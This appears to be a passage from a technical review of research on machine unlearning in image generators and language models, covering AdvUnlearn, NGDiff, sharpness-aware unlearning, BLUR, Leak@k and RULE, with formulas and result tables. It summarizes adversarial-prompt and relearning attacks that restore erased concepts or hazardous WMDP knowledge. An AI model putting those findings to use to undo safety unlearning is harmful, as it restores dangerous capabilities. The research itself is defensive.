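A bilevel problem fits better than a min–max problem because the attacker's loss is not the exact opposite of the defender's. In practice, the method takes 30 small steps on the prompt for every step on the model. The lower-level problem is nonconvex, so Hong's 2020 and 2021 theorems don't apply.

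The first attempt resisted attacks better but produced worse images. Zhang and colleagues then added a retain term, which penalizes any change in the model's predictions on 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" some object. A language model had removed prompts related to the erased concept. They also moved the training from the UNet, the network that predicts the noise, to the text encoder, the smaller network that converts the prompt into numbers. The table shows the results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The distance from real images is FID, a standard measure, and lower is better in both columns.

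| Method | Part trained | Attacks that succeed | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | UNet | 73% | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training | UNet | 43% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn, with retain term | UNet | 65% | 19.9 |
| ESD | text encoder | 4% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn, with retain term | text encoder | 21% | 19.3 |

On the UNet, adding the retain term lost much of the robustness gained from adversarial training. The good result needed both changes, since plain ESD on the text encoder stopped nearly every attack only by ruining the images. Attacks meant to recover Van Gogh's style succeeded 2% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 36% of the time against ESD.

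These rates are for an attack that searches over words and was not used in training. A stronger attack, which searches over the continuous vectors that represent words inside the model, still succeeded 39% of the time for nudity and 28% for Van Gogh. Someone who can change the model's internal inputs can therefore often recover the concept.

The trained text encoder also works in other image generators without further training. It cut the attack success rate from 96% to 16% in the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90% to 61% in DreamShaper. Training is slow, taking about 79 seconds per iteration on one graphics processor, or roughly 22 hours for the 1,000 iterations used. Training with a one-step version of the attack, which draws on Liu and Hong's 2022 work on fast adversarial training, cut the time per iteration to 12 seconds but raised the attack success rate from 21%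 to 29%.

### Balancing two gradients

The October 2024 paper from Amazon, which Liu did not co-write, leaves attackers aside and asks how to weigh forgetting against retaining at each step. Let $g_R$ and $g_F$ be the gradients of the ordinary training loss on the retain set and the forget set. The first loss should fall and the second should rise. The usual approach, gradient difference, steps against $g_R-g_F$ with fixed weights, so whichever gradient is longer decides the direction. Bu and colleagues divide each gradient by its length first:

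$$g=\frac{g_R}{\|g_R\|}-\frac{g_F}{\|g_F\|},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,g.$$

If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients, a small step with normalized gradients changes the retain loss by about $-\eta\|g_R\|(1-\cos\varphi)$ and the forget loss by about $+\eta\|g_F\|(1-\cos\varphi)$. The retain loss therefore falls and the forget loss rises, as intended, unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction. Suppose $g_R=(1,0)$ and $g_F=(3,4)$. Without normalization, and with a weight of one half on each gradient, the step raises the retain loss by $\eta$. With normalization, $g=(0.4,-0.8)$, so the retain loss falls by $0.4\eta$ and the forget loss rises by $2\eta$.

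This only holds for small steps, so the method, NGDiff, also chooses the step size $\eta$. Every ten iterations it measures the retain loss at the current point, one step forward and one step back, then fits a parabola through the three values and sets $\eta$ to reach its lowest point. This uses the curvature along one direction without forming the Hessian.

Bu and colleagues also argue that the method ends at a Pareto optimal model, meaning that no other model does better on one loss without doing worse on the other. This offers limited reassurance because the underlying result requires a global minimum, which nonconvex training rarely guarantees, and because a model that has forgotten nothing can also be Pareto optimal.

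The evidence for NGDiff is therefore mainly experimental. The table gives results for forgetting a tenth of TOFU. In each cell, the first number measures how much the model still reproduces of the text it was meant to forget, and the second measures how well it answers questions about the rest. Both were about 1 before unlearning. Ideally, the first would fall to 0 and the second would stay at 1.

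| Language model | Gradient difference, equal weights | NPO | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.03 and 0.31 | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.02 and 0.75 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.00 and 0.31 | 0.02 and 0.11 | 0.02 and 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.00 and 0.25 | 0.03 and 0.14 | 0.05 and 0.79 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.01 and 0.32 | 0.71 and 0.68 | 0.00 and 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 and 0.94 | 0.39 and 0.34 | 0.01 and 1.00 |

NGDiff made all five models forget the text, and four of them retained most of the rest. With hand-tuned step sizes, Phi-1.5 still scored 0.61 on the retained questions after NGDiff, about twice its score after gradient difference, so most of the gain there came from the normalization.

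The comparison with NPO is less convincing, because the NPO loss that Bu and colleagues give has no retain term. On MUSE, a benchmark that includes BBC news articles, their version of NPO reduced Llama2-7B's score on retained data from 0.65 to zero, while NGDiff kept it at 0.56. In Hong's next unlearning paper, NPO with a retain term kept about three-quarters of the original score on the same benchmark and base model.

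### Guarding against relearning

Bu and colleagues tested their models immediately after unlearning. Other researchers had found that briefly training an unlearned model on a few examples from the forget set can restore what it seemed to have lost. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Fan, Jia and colleagues looked for a defence. The paper joins Hong's two lines of work. Liu and his students wrote it with Hong and Anil Ramakrishna of Amazon, who also co-wrote NGDiff.

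Relearning changes the model's weights, where the attacks on image generators changed its prompts. Call the weight change $\delta$. If the attacker wants to undo the forgetting, the worst change is the one that raises the forget loss most. A defender who wants the forgetting to survive every change of length up to $\rho$ should then solve a min–max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta)\Bigr]+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

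For small $\rho$, the forget loss is nearly a straight slope around $\theta$, so $\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\delta^\top\nabla\ell_f(\theta)$. The worst $\delta$ then points straight uphill at full length:

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|}.$$

Putting this back into the approximation gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta)\ \approx\ \ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|.$$

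Guarding against the worst small weight change therefore amounts to penalizing the length of the forget gradient. Suppose $\rho=0.01$ and one model has a forget loss of 0.1 with a gradient of length 50, while another has a loss of 0.2 with a gradient of length 5. The penalized losses are 0.6 and 0.25, so the second model is better by this measure, although it has forgotten slightly less. The penalty matters even at a stationary point of the standard objective, because the forget gradient there only has to cancel $\lambda$ times the retain gradient and can still be long.

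Differentiating the penalty would require the Hessian. Fan and colleagues avoid this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had invented to help models perform well on new data. Each step moves the weights uphill by $\delta^*$, computes the forget gradient there, and then updates the original weights using that gradient plus $\lambda$ times the retain gradient. This requires computing one extra forget gradient per step.

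They tested SAM on a language model with seven billion parameters, using the biosecurity part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The table shows their results converted to percentages of questions answered correctly, so lower is better, and guessing among four options gives 25%. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set. Relearning made one pass through the examples, except in the last column.

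| Method | After unlearning | Relearning on 20 examples | On 40 | On 60 | On 20, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| Gradient difference | 27 | 55 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 28 | 35 | 55 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 34 | 61 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 34 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 59 |

Forty examples were enough to bring the NPO model nearly back to its performance before unlearning. With SAM, the recovery was slower but still large. SAM also lowered NPO's score on a test of general knowledge from 44% to 42%. SAM helped RMU least, probably because RMU changes only three of the model's 32 layers, while relearning can change all of them.

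Fan and colleagues also tried other ways of smoothing the forget loss, including the gradient-length penalty. After three passes over 20 examples, the NPO model with that penalty scored 57%, against 41% with SAM, so the formula is more useful for explaining SAM than for replacing it. SAM also preserved the forgetting under adversarial prompts, which had undone it in plain NPO.

The gains on MUSE were smaller. For the news articles, the score for copied text was 58.3 before unlearning and 0 after it, with or without SAM. Relearning raised it to 56.6 for NPO alone and 51.5 for NPO with SAM. For the Harry Potter books, the score was 99.6 before unlearning. After relearning, it was 67.5 for NPO alone and 58.4 with SAM. A larger $\rho$ of 0.1 reduced the books score after relearning to 53.0, but performance on the retain set fell from 35.5 to 23.9.

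This may be partly because the derivation covers only changes of length up to $\rho$, which Fan and colleagues set at 0.01, and a real attacker can make larger changes.

### The Open Philanthropy grant

In May 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on risks from advanced AI, awarded Hong, Liu and Shiyu Chang a two-year grant to work on the theory and algorithms of unlearning in language models. Chang had worked with them on the 2022 adversarial training paper. The project's title begins "Invariance in LLM Unlearning" (OptimAI-Lab, 2025). "Invariance" probably refers to invariant risk minimization, a way of training models to hold up across different settings. Liu and Hong had published on this method in 2023.

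OptimAI-Lab's announcement does not state the amount of Hong's grant. In the same month, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $584,108 over two years for work on robust unlearning under Virginia Smith and Steven Wu, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2025). That grant came from a request for proposals on technical AI safety, and OptimAI-Lab lists Hong's grant under the same area.

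## Forgetting first, and testing whether models forget, 2025 to 2026

Sharpness-aware unlearning still minimized a weighted sum of a forget loss and a retain loss. Hong's next unlearning method, which he developed with Liu's group and Amazon colleagues, replaces the sum with a bilevel problem. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *BLUR*, put forgetting at the lower level and retaining at the upper:

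$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ r(\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad\Theta=\arg\min_\theta f(\theta).$$

Here $f$ is the average forget loss and $r$ is the average retain loss. The upper level picks the parameter setting that keeps the most of everything else, out of all those that forget as well as possible. Hong's 2020 and 2021 theorems don't cover this problem, because the two levels share their variables and the upper level affects the result only if the lower level has multiple solutions.

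Reisizadeh and colleagues' main argument for this order is that requests to forget are usually prompted by privacy law or safety. In those cases, they argue, partial removal is a failure, while a loss of ability elsewhere is regrettable but tolerable. They also found that a fixed weight doesn't keep the priorities fixed. When they ran NPO on news articles with equal weights, the forget and retain gradients conflicted most of the time, and the combined step kept switching which loss it favoured. They say the reverse order works less well but give no results for it.

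### Removing the conflict

BLUR takes the retain gradient, removes the part that lies along the forget gradient, and adds the forget gradient back with a weight $\gamma$:

$$u=\gamma\nabla f+\nabla r-\frac{\langle\nabla f,\nabla r\rangle}{\|\nabla f\|^2}\nabla f,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta u.$$

Suppose the forget gradient is $(1,0)$ and the retain gradient is $(-2,1)$. Their sum is $(-1,1)$, and a step against it with a small step size $\eta$ raises the forget loss by $\eta$. BLUR first reduces the retain gradient to $(0,1)$. With $\gamma=1$ it steps against $(1,1)$, which lowers the forget loss by $\eta$ but raises the retain loss by $\eta$. With $\gamma=0.25$ it steps against $(0.25,1)$, which lowers the forget loss by $0.25\eta$ and the retain loss by $0.5\eta$. In this example, any positive $\gamma$ below $0.5$ lowers both losses.

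For any positive $\gamma$, a small enough step lowers the forget loss by about $\eta\gamma\|\nabla f\|^2$, however large the retain gradient is, which no fixed $\lambda$ in the weighted sum guarantees. The drawback is that BLUR also discards the shared part when the two gradients agree. If the retain gradient were $(2,1)$, the plain sum would lower the forget loss by $3\eta$ and BLUR with $\gamma=1$ by only $\eta$.

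The method still requires choosing a value for $\gamma$. The first version of the paper, *BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2025), sets $\gamma$ to 1 when the forget loss is NPO and to 0.00125 when the losses come from RMU, the method that scrambles internal representations.

### What the theorem guarantees

To show that the bilevel problem differs from a weighted sum, Reisizadeh and colleagues minimize $(\theta-2)^2$ over the minimizers of $|\theta-1|+|\theta+1|$, which are all the points from $-1$ to $1$. The answer is $\theta=1$. They state that the weighted sum $(\theta-2)^2+\lambda(|\theta-1|+|\theta+1|)$ is not equivalent, and that a very large $\lambda$ would allow any point in the interval. But for every finite $\lambda\ge1$ the sum has a single minimum, at exactly $\theta=1$. (In this example $\lambda$ multiplies the lower-level loss, whereas in the standard unlearning objective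 it multiplies the retain loss.)

The contrast does appear if the lower-level loss is smooth, for example if it is zero between $-1$ and $1$ and $(|\theta|-1)^2$ outside. The weighted sum then has its minimum at $1+1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 1.5 for $\lambda=1$ and 1.1 for $\lambda=9$. The minimum approaches 1 as $\lambda$ grows but doesn't reach it for any finite $\lambda$.

The convergence theorem holds even if neither loss is convex. It assumes that the gradients of $f$ and $r$ change by at most a constant times the distance moved, and that both losses and both gradients stay below a fixed bound. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the squared lengths of the forget gradient and the update, averaged over $T$ steps, shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ and $1/T^{1/4}$, respectively. Making the first bound ten times smaller takes 100 times as many steps, and making the second ten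 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many.

The usual retain loss, $-\log\pi$, has no upper bound, so the assumption can only hold in the region reached during training. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, while the experiments estimated them from small batches.

More fundamentally, both quantities can go to zero far from the bilevel answer. If BLUR starts at $\theta=-3$ in the smooth example, it moves to $\theta=-1$, because with one variable all of the retain gradient lies along the forget gradient and BLUR removes all of it. The forget gradient and the update both vanish there, as the theorem guarantees, but the retain loss is 9 instead of the 1 it would be at $\theta=1$. A language model has billions of variables, and so far more room to improve the retain loss in directions perpendicular to the forget gradient, but the theorem doesn't rule out the same outcome.

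### Results on three benchmarks

The case for BLUR therefore rests on experiments. TOFU has 20 questions about each of its fictitious authors. The standard for perfect forgetting is a model retrained without the questions about some of those authors. The table gives results for a model with one billion parameters. The match to the retrained model is scored from 0 to 1, and utility measures the model's other knowledge. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no reference model.

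| Method | Match, 5% forgotten | Match, 10% forgotten | Utility, 5% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| NPO | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| SimNPO | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| BLUR with NPO | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

BLUR matched the retrained model far better than NPO did and kept slightly more utility, though less than SimNPO.

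MUSE uses real news articles and books. It measures how much forgotten text a model copies word for word, whether the model shows signs of having been trained on that text, and how well it answers questions about both forgotten and retained text. The results here are for news.

| Method | Copied text | Questions on forgotten articles | Privacy leakage (target 0) | Questions on retained articles |
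|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 43.9 | 109.4 | 37.5 |
| NGDiff | 0.0 | 35.7 | 109.5 | 41.8 |
| BLUR with NPO | 0.0 | 29.0 | 109.5 | 46.7 |

BLUR has the best balance between the two sets of questions, but its privacy score of 109.5 is further from the target than the original model's −99.8. The change of sign probably means that BLUR overshot the target. A model that has never seen the articles still scores 20.8 for reproducing their wording, while BLUR scores zero. Someone testing for unusual behaviour on these articles might therefore detect that the articles had been singled out. NPO and NGDiff have the same problem.

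On MUSE's books, BLUR scored 52.7 on retained questions, ahead of SimNPO's 49.3 and NPO's 31.8. The MUSE comparison somewhat favours BLUR because Reisizadeh and colleagues searched for its best settings but mostly took the other methods' settings from earlier papers.

WMDP covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The model learned the material during its original training, so there is no retrained model to compare it with. The target is instead 25% accuracy, which is what guessing would give. BLUR with RMU's losses cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 26.9%, while RMU alone cut it to 31.2%. Both kept about 57% accuracy on general knowledge. BLUR with NPO reached 27.6% on biology but kept only 48.4% on general knowledge. The paper's plain NPO baseline did much worse, with 42.5% on biology and 40.0% on general knowledge. However, in the sharpness-aware paper,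 Liu and Hong's team had already brought NPO down to 26% on biology while keeping 44% on general knowledge, so much of BLUR's lead over NPO probably comes from a weak baseline.

BLUR did not stop relearning. After further training on 600 samples from the forgotten news, the copied-text score rose from 0 to 48.4, against 56.6 for NPO. (An unrelated benchmark for relearning, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses, is also named BLUR.)

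### The opposite order

Other researchers have since tried bilevel unlearning. In *Ofmu*, Asif and Amiri (2026) restore the model's utility in the outer step, as BLUR does. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) reverse the order, using an inner loop to repair the retained knowledge and then an outer loop to take one small forgetting step. They reason that a bilevel method runs several inner steps for every outer one, so forgetting in the inner loop would damage the model for several steps before any repair.

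That is a fair objection to double-loop methods, but BLUR has no inner loop and combines both gradients in a single step. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' own tests also give their argument mixed support. On the Harry Potter books, swapping the two levels of BLADE cut its combined score from 0.823 to 0.506, but removing the repair loop lowered it only to 0.819.

Their paper is more useful as an outside test of BLUR. The table compares their utility scores for BLUR with NPO, averaged over five runs, to those in Hong's paper. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

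| Test | Hong's paper | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 5% forgotten | 0.52 | 0.518 |
| TOFU, 10% forgotten | 0.55 | 0.089 |
| MUSE, books | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| MUSE, news | 0.467 | 0.274 |

The two papers' results are close on two tests and far apart on the others. On TOFU with 10% forgotten, the standard deviation across the five runs was 0.14, larger than the average, so at least one run must have kept much more utility than the rest. BLUR with NPO therefore seems sensitive to its settings. On the news articles, Hong and his co-authors had found that one learning rate was too small to make the model forget, while a rate 2.5 times larger worked. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had less reason to tune BLUR carefully, but a user who wants to delete data would face the same difficulty. Their method has a weakness similar to BLUR's, since its forgetting degrades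 under relearning.

### Asking the same question many times

BLUR's results all describe a single answer to each question. Benchmarks usually test unlearned models with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Deployed models often sample from the probabilities instead, so an unlikely answer can appear if someone asks the same question enough times.

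Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, proposed a measure for this risk. Hong and Liu are co-authors, and the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper in 2026. If $S_j$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how much the $j$-th sampled answer reveals, then

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb E\bigl[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\bigr].$$

This is the expected score of the worst of $k$ answers. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, one can estimate it by drawing $n$ answers, counting the $c$ that leak, and computing

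$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose one of four answers leaks. For $k=1$ the estimate is 0.25. For $k=2$ it is 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs include the leaking answer. For $k=4$ it is 1.

An average leak rate would hide the answers that leak only with sampling. With greedy decoding, the NPO model leaked the answers to 19% of the TOFU questions it was supposed to have forgotten. With sampling, the answers that had seemed safe leaked 10.7% of the time, but those that had leaked with greedy decoding leaked only 62.4% of the time, so the average rose only slightly, to 20.5%.

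Leaks tend to grow once they have started. One forgotten news fact was that a driving test costs £45.50. After the pound sign, the unlearned model gave the digit 4 a probability of only 0.18, but by the time it had written "£45.5" it gave the final zero a probability of 0.86. (These figures are averages over just two leaking samples.)

### RULE and the retrained model

To reduce such leaks, Reisizadeh and colleagues developed RULE, which trains the model on its own leaks. On TOFU it works as follows:

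1. Unlearn the model with an existing method.
2. Sample 20 answers to each forget question and five to each retain question.
3. Use a separate language model to check which answers imply the correct one. Add the correct answers to forget questions to the forget set, and those to retain questions to the retain set.
4. Unlearn again on the larger sets, and repeat from step 2 for three rounds in all.

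The whole process takes about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning. The table shows leak@k after forgetting a tenth of TOFU, with 200 sampled answers per question and no restriction on which tokens the model could use. The last column is the average score on questions about the other authors.

| Model | $k=1$ | $k=16$ | $k=128$ | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
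| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR with NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

The second row is the most informative. The retrained model's training data left out the forgotten authors, who are fictional, yet the model answered about 62% of the questions about them correctly at least once in 128 attempts per question. It must have guessed, helped by clues in the questions and by what it had learned about the other authors. Guesses are much more likely to succeed over many attempts, since a 1% chance of being right on each attempt becomes a 72% chance of being right at least once in 128.

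Leak@k counts correct answers whether the model remembers them or guesses them. Reisizadeh and colleagues write that current methods give only an "illusion" of forgetting, but BLUR's score of 0.552 is not evidence that its model still remembers the authors, because the retrained model scores higher at every $k$ in the table. NPO and gradient difference score above the retrained model, which is better evidence of remaining knowledge. A fairer measure would subtract the retrained model's score on each question, since a model could guess badly on most questions and still remember a few answers. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) makes a similar correction to a different measure, the share of forgotten tokens that a model predicts correctly, by comparing it with the share the model would get right by chance.

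RULE's 0.041 raises the opposite question, because a model that had never seen the data would be right far more often. RULE treats lucky guesses as leaks and trains the model not to make them, so the model learns to avoid correct answers. That may suit a company that wants no one to ever see a certain answer, but it is further from the usual aim of unlearning, which is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data.

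The TOFU test also suits RULE unusually well, because RULE trains on the same 400 questions that the test asks and selects leaks with the same scoring method. For news, Reisizadeh and colleagues wrote new training questions and checked that none overlapped with the test, and the gain was much smaller. At $k=128$, the score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 0.94 for NPO, 0.79 for BLUR and 0.68 for RULE, which started from the BLUR model. RULE was slightly worse than BLUR at $k=1$ and on retained questions.

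Even for news, a correct answer doesn't prove that unlearning failed. When asked how many jobs Vodafone would cut, the retrained model gave the right figure, 11,000, in one of 128 samples. It may have learned the number from another article.

Guessing matters most for multiple choice. Random guessing among WMDP's four options would score 0.25 at $k=1$ and 0.90 at $k=8$. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also had a language model judge free-form answers, and found that RMU's leaks still grew with more samples. NPO showed no leaks, but only because it had ruined the model's answers. The NPO model chose "Sorry, I don't know the answer" 94% of the time when that was added as a fifth option, and its free-form answers were often gibberish.

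### Outside criticism and Hong's own position

Critics of the field have raised two further problems, although neither of the papers below tested BLUR or RULE. The first is that a person who asks a company to delete their data can't see whether it has done so. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) scored eleven methods on forgetting, retaining, hiding the deletion from outsiders, and letting the company demonstrate the deletion. None met all four criteria. NPO failed only on retaining, while RMU failed on both retaining and hiding the deletion. The hiding criterion resembles the MUSE privacy score, on which BLUR did very badly.

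The second problem is how researchers compare methods. Shkabrii and colleagues point out that most papers test only one trained model per method, though each method can produce many different balances between forgetting and retaining. The ranking can then depend on how the researchers chose that model. BLUR's tables have this weakness, and its uneven results in other researchers' tests suggest that the weakness matters.

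Hong and his co-authors accept part of this. The BLUR paper describes verifying complete and irreversible unlearning as an open problem. In *Leak@k* they call reliable unlearning essential for ethical deployment and regulatory compliance. The paper acknowledges support from JPMorgan Chase and Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme.

These are joint statements about unlearning, and Hong's lab presents its work mainly as optimization. The OptimAI-Lab page lists alignment and differential privacy among its research themes, but not unlearning. The 2026 machine learning conference accepted five papers by the group, and *Leak@k* was the only one about unlearning. The others dealt with AI agents, language model training, programming for graphics processors and the use of graphical interfaces. That May, Hong spoke at Northwestern University about how classical optimization can speed up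 the training of large models.
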